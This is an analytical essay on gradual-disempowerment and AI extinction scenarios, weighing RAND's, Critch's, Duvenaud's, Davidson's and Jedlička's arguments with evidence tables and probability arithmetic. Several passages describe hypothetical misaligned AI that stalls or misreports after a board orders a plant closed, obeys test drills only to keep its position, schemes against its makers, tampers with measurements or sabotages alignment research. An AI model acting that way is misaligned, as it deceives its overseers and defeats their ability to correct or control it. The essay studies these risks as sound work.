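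Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, a US research organization, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would be harder than many people assume. RAND examined scenarios in which AI used nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or greenhouse gases. According to The Sociable, such an AI would need to aim for extinction, have access to key machinery, be able to survive without human maintainers, and be able to persuade or deceive people. Vermeer concluded that the plan would fail if any of these conditions were not met, ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports.

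Only part of this list applies to the production web. Its companies have no plan to kill anyone, and they may not need to deceive people to get their factories, because they build them openly while customers are happy. But they also don't look for survivors, which RAND's AI would have to do after a pandemic. People would die only where they could no longer find food, water, clean air or bearable temperatures, so the damage would have to reach everywhere for everyone to die.

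The extinction story requires a loss of human steering, which could happen in three ways. The AI could be misaligned, the owners could lose effective control, or the owners could accept extinction. Any one of these would be enough. If they were independent and had chances of 20, 10 and 5 percent, the chance of at least one would be about 32 percent. A critic who treated all three as required would multiply the chances and get 0.1 percent.

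Governments also have to fail for the extinction story to work, though this isn't always a separate condition. If the same misaligned AI runs the companies and advises the regulators, the government has probably failed already. If the companies' AI is aligned, governments may still fail because each refuses to limit its own industry before its rivals do.

Waste heat would kill everyone only if industry became enormous, but Vermeer thinks a few hundred million tonnes of extremely potent greenhouse gases could also make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. Chip plants, aluminum smelters and electrical equipment already leak roughly 30,000 tonnes a year of the longest-lasting gases of this kind. If the leaks doubled every year along with industry, they would add up to 300 million tonnes in about 13 years. By then industry would be about 10,000 times its present size, so waste heat would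 already have become deadly. The gases therefore matter mainly if someone makes them on purpose, which nobody in the production web has a reason to do.

The extinction story also doesn't require all industry to stay on Earth, because a given amount of industry on the ground would do the same damage no matter how much more was in orbit.

For humanity to go extinct, everyone has to die, not just almost everyone. Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that if people lose control to AI, they will probably never regain it, which would give the AI billions of years to kill any survivors. Survivors would have to hold out for as long as the danger lasted. This argument is stronger for AI that hunts people than for companies that merely neglect them.

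### What would count as evidence?

People could look for signs of each condition long before anyone was in danger of extinction.

| Condition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining machine economy | A group of mines, factories and power plants runs for a year without human staff and makes its own spare parts | Plants keep stopping for repairs that only people can do |
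| Human wishes no longer steer it | A board orders a profitable plant to close, and the AI stalls or misreports what it has done | AI systems at many companies promptly obey unannounced orders that cost the companies money |
| Governments do not stop it | Officials drop a pollution limit because a company threatens to cut off supplies | Rival governments cap heat and land use and let one another's inspectors check |
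| Industry grows several hundredfold | World energy use starts doubling every two or three years | Energy use keeps growing by about 2 percent a year long after AI can do most work |
| Enough growth happens on Earth | Companies cover farmland while cheap launch capacity stands idle | Factories on the Moon make most of the parts for further factories |
| Nobody shelters survivors | Every shelter depends on the same AI companies for parts and power | Several hundred people live in a sealed site for ten years without outside supplies |

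A drill in which the board closes a plant would be much more informative if the AI failed it than if the AI passed. A misaligned AI that suspected a test could obey to keep its position. Suppose the AI has a 20 percent chance of being misaligned, a misaligned AI passes the drill 90 percent of the time, and an aligned one passes 99 percent of the time. The chance of misalignment then falls only to about 18.5 percent after a pass but rises to about 71 percent after a failure.

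The website *Tracking AI Influence* already gathers measures of how far AI has taken over human roles in the economy, culture and the state. Duvenaud told Wiblin that one of his co-authors was helping to create a Gradual Disempowerment Index, but he admitted that the central claims are hard to measure. The share of people with jobs, for instance, might be the wrong measure.

Duvenaud is also helping to train language models on text written before about 1930. Researchers can ask such a model to predict headlines from 1940, check the answers, and improve their method. They could then apply it to a current model to predict headlines from 2035. This would test whether anyone can forecast slow social change, although no period in the training data includes an economy that can run without people.

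### Three protections

Another critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked the paper's authors which of today's protections they expected to fail first. The critic named three properties that the world has now and might well keep:

- AI systems are aligned well enough that their makers can easily prevent blatant lying and tampering with measurements.
- Highly productive AI systems don't get strong property rights before people are fairly confident that the systems are aligned.
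- The great powers never reach a point where a war that could destroy humanity looks like a good idea.

While these three properties hold, the critic argued, the owners of capital will be human, will know what their AI is doing and will be able to change it. Politicians will be in the same position with the state's AI. The critic was least sure of the first property, and guessed at a 20 percent chance of AI that schemes against its makers and a 10 percent chance of blatant lying even without scheming. Together these give a 28 percent chance that the property fails. The critic also agreed that any of the three would be hard to restore once lost.

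One of the paper's co-authors replied, adding that the others might not agree with every point. The co-author thought people could probably prevent blatant lying, but that this wouldn't prevent most of the harm. Companies can manipulate people with statements that are technically true and do damage by pursuing a narrow goal ruthlessly. The prospect of war could create dangerous pressure even if no war came.

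The co-author expected the property about AI rights to fail first, in practice if not in law, because competition would push people to let AI make more and more decisions and overseeing it would be hard. Another participant suggested that an AI could do without legal rights by working through a person who lent it a bank account and a legal identity.

The co-author also doubted that people would stop something just because it was obviously bad. A chief executive can shut down a harmful department, but if every competitor has a similar department, closing one does little good. Politicians already leave some terrible conditions in place because of the incentives they face.

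The critic wasn't satisfied and asked for a "simple caricature scenario" in which every step was plausible. It had to end with AI systems spreading through space in pursuit of values no human endorsed while the last people slowly starved, not with shareholders or a dictator in charge. The critic wanted to know how the shareholders had lost their purchasing power. The critic also asked why, if everyone was starving while the government built gold statues of AI gods, a politician couldn't win an election by promising to stop building them.

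Duvenaud came close to such a story in his interview. He imagined a family living in luxury on an acre of land, cut off from the machine economy. The rest of society comes to see them as "criminally decadent," because the land and energy that support a few human brains could run perhaps millions of virtual beings that society considers more deserving. This explains why someone might want to take the acre, but not how the people who owned the machines lost the power to refuse, because the story begins after people have stopped steering the economy.

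In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson tried to construct a more complete version of the story. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. In his scenario, using AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power brings a large competitive advantage. People come to accept an AI spending some of its resources on making paperclips, and most prefer AI that plays down the long-term danger. Those who object start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected.

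But his version needs AI to stay somewhat misaligned for years, which Davidson doubted. He expected people to assign millions of AI systems to alignment research, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human. If the systems were aligned well enough to make real progress, each generation could help align the next one better. If they sabotaged the research, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He acknowledged that partial misalignment might last if AI systems did only what scored well, or if people knew how to align AI and chose not to.

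None of the three properties concerns the speed of industrial growth or the existence of shelters. Losing all three would make extinction more likely, but the story would still need an explanation of why industry grew so large on Earth and why nobody survived.

### Where is the resistance?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for treating society as passive. He examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that in both, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and that neither allows much for people seeing what is happening, organizing and changing the outcome.

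Jedlička lists several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. People act on their beliefs about AI even when those beliefs are false, just as depositors who think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Beliefs can also lead to organized action. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers did the same in the early 1830s. More recently, screenwriters went on strike partly over AI, and other opponents have tried hunger strikes and poisoning training data. He imagines a future conflict between a bloc whose income depends on AI and a resistance movement of people who have lost their work or autonomy.

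He also thinks AI is unlikely to disempower people everywhere in the same way, because the United States, China and the European Union have different laws and institutions. Decisions about who controls today's AI models could also be hard to reverse, like the 1846 law that settled a contest between railway gauges in Britain.

Jedlička calls the result a "social singularity," a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect extremely powerful AI, perhaps before it arrives. He gives no probabilities, and the mechanisms don't all make extinction less likely. Protests could lead to limits on industry while governments still need voters and workers. They could also lead frightened governments to automate their police sooner, or could turn a dispute between countries into a war. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived.

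Differences between countries protect people's political power better than the atmosphere. Even if the European Union kept humans in charge of every European company, factories elsewhere could still make Europe too hot for humans.

Critch's 2021 story is less vulnerable to this criticism than the scenarios Jedlička examines, because people in it realize what is happening, though too late to stop the companies. Generous retirement packages and cheap goods may explain why people are calm earlier, but they don't explain why nobody resists while farmland and drinking water are disappearing and people still have some power.

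### What do the published probabilities describe?

Several people in this debate have given numbers, but for very different events. Two of Critch's figures concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental work people can.

| Who | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Critch, 2021 | This century, two or more cultures gradually give up control of their AI and the safety of its economic activity, until humans die out involuntarily | At least 10% |
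| Critch, 2021 | A single AI system or group takes over the world | At most about 3% |
| Critch, 2024 | Humanity loses control of one of the first few AGI systems and dies out as a result | About 35% |
| Critch, 2024 | Humanity gets through that stage but gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI and dies out by 2050 | A further 50% |
| Duvenaud, 2025 | By 2100, almost everything he values has been destroyed, though people may not literally be dead | 70–80% |
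| A participant in the debate over the three properties | Gradual disempowerment, or extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy | About 40% |
| Davidson | Every human loses power although people have solved alignment | About a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment |
| Assadi | Extinction, enslavement or something similar | 5–10% if AI has property rights, perhaps twice that if not |
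| Redwood Research | Extinction, assuming that misaligned AI has already taken over | About 25% |

Only two of these rows, Critch's 10 percent and his further 50 percent, describe something like the production web. They can't be compared directly, because Critch offered the 10 percent as a minimum for *involuntary* extinction, while the later estimate includes an economy that some people knowingly allow to replace humanity. In 2021 he said his estimates had fallen a good deal over the previous three years, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were putting pressure on the industry.

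In 2024 Critch put the overall chance of extinction through the gradual process at 50 percent, but he was more pessimistic about that process than this figure suggests. The process can cause extinction only if humanity survives the first stage, which he gave a 65 percent chance. If humanity does survive it, he put the chance of later extinction at 50/65, or about 77 percent.

If heat is the cause of extinction, Critch's dates require industry to grow near the fast end of the estimates, with nobody managing to slow it. He expected AGI most likely before the end of 2029, and the last deaths in the gradual case between 2040 and 2050. On the fastest of the growth paths based on Binder's estimates, industry would use about a thousand times today's energy roughly 14 years after human-level AI, or around 2043. If energy use doubled every two years after a slow start, it would reach that level in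 about 2051. Critch also includes pollution and war, which could kill people sooner.

Duvenaud's 70 to 80 percent estimate includes sudden AI takeovers as well as gradual disempowerment. The future he considers most likely begins with gradual disempowerment and ends in an alignment failure or a faster takeover. Much of the estimate also depends on his values. He told Wiblin that it would be only 5 to 10 percent if he thought a world of competing machines was good in itself, mostly because a single stable power might lock in the wrong values. Humans could be extinct in some of the futures he would then consider good, so neither number is a probability of extinction.

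Most of the sceptics have not given a probability of extinction. Carl Shulman wrote in 2021 that reasonably effective alignment of each AI with its principal seemed to "eliminate a supermajority of the risk," but he didn't say how large the risk was. Davidson estimated the probability of total disempowerment despite aligned AI only relative to that of the alternatives. Someone who gave the alternatives a 30 percent chance would put such disempowerment at about 3 percent, and extinction from that cause lower still.

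Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimate either, but they explain how to get from the chance of a catastrophe to the chance of a permanent loss. Applied to extinction, their method multiplies the chance of a civilization-wide catastrophe by the chance that it kills everyone, then adds the chance that humans die out without one. If a catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of happening and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone if it does, and humans have a 1 percent chance of dying out without one, the total is 3 percent. Two people who agree on the chance of a catastrophe can therefore differ tenfold on the chance of extinction because they disagree about how likely it is that anyone would survive.

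### Multiplying the conditions

Multiplying probabilities for the six conditions gives a result that is very sensitive to the inputs. If the conditions are independent and each has a 90 percent chance, the chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. If each has a 30 percent chance, it is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07 percent. Tripling each input multiplies the result by 729. If all six are equally likely, each would need a probability of about 68 percent to match Critch's 10 percent from 2021, and about 89 percent to match his 50 percent from 2024.

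Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps can make almost anything look improbable. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses the statistician Nate Silver's forecast for Donald Trump's first campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, or about 1.6 percent overall. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning put his chance at 25 percent, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. If a candidate passes four stages, the original estimates were probably too low, so the estimates for the last two should rise.

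A forecaster should estimate the probability of each condition assuming that the earlier ones hold. If industry has grown several hundredfold on Earth against the wishes of people who want to live, governments have failed so far, and the probability of government failure should be higher than the 30 percent that seemed reasonable at the start.

Misaligned AI could make several conditions true at once. It could ignore its owners, mislead the officials who are supposed to regulate it, and let the shelters' supplies run out. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the companies' AI is badly misaligned. If it is, each of the six conditions has a 90 percent chance of holding, and if it isn't, each has a 15 percent chance. The overall chance of each condition is still

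0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3.

But the chance that all six hold is

0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.15⁶ ≈ 0.106,

or nearly 11 percent. This is about 146 times the result of plain multiplication, with exactly the same chance for each condition. Nearly all of it comes from the cases in which AI is misaligned. If the AI is aligned, the chance is about 1 in 88,000.

These inputs exaggerate the effect of misalignment, which has little to do with whether factories can run without people or how fast they grow. If misalignment affects only human steering, government action and shelters, and the other three conditions each stay at an independent 30 percent, the combined probability falls to 0.4 percent. But the other three may also share a cause, such as very fast automation, which would make factories self-sufficient and leave little time to move them into space. If fast automation affects these three just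 as misalignment affects the first three, and the two causes are independent, the combined probability is about 2.2 percent.

One condition can also make another less likely. Severe warming would frighten voters and leaders, so it might make government action more likely. If severe warming and government failure each had a 50 percent chance and were independent, the chance of both would be 25 percent. If severe warming cut the chance of government failure to 10 percent, the chance of both would be 5 percent. Jedlička's complaint about missing negative feedback is partly that forecasters leave out links like this one.

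Forecasters can make the reverse mistake with a list of alternatives, overestimating the total chance by treating them as independent. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* compares disjunctive arguments with multiple-stage ones. Critch and Krueger's 2020 human fragility argument is open to this mistake because it relies on many paths to an unlivable Earth, each of them improbable. Twenty independent paths with a 5 percent chance each would give a 64 percent chance that at least one happened. But poisoned rivers, lost farmland and overheating could all result from the same uncontrolled industry. If every path requires industry to escape human control, and that has a 10 percent chance, the chance that any of them happens cannot exceed 10 percent, however many paths are on the list.
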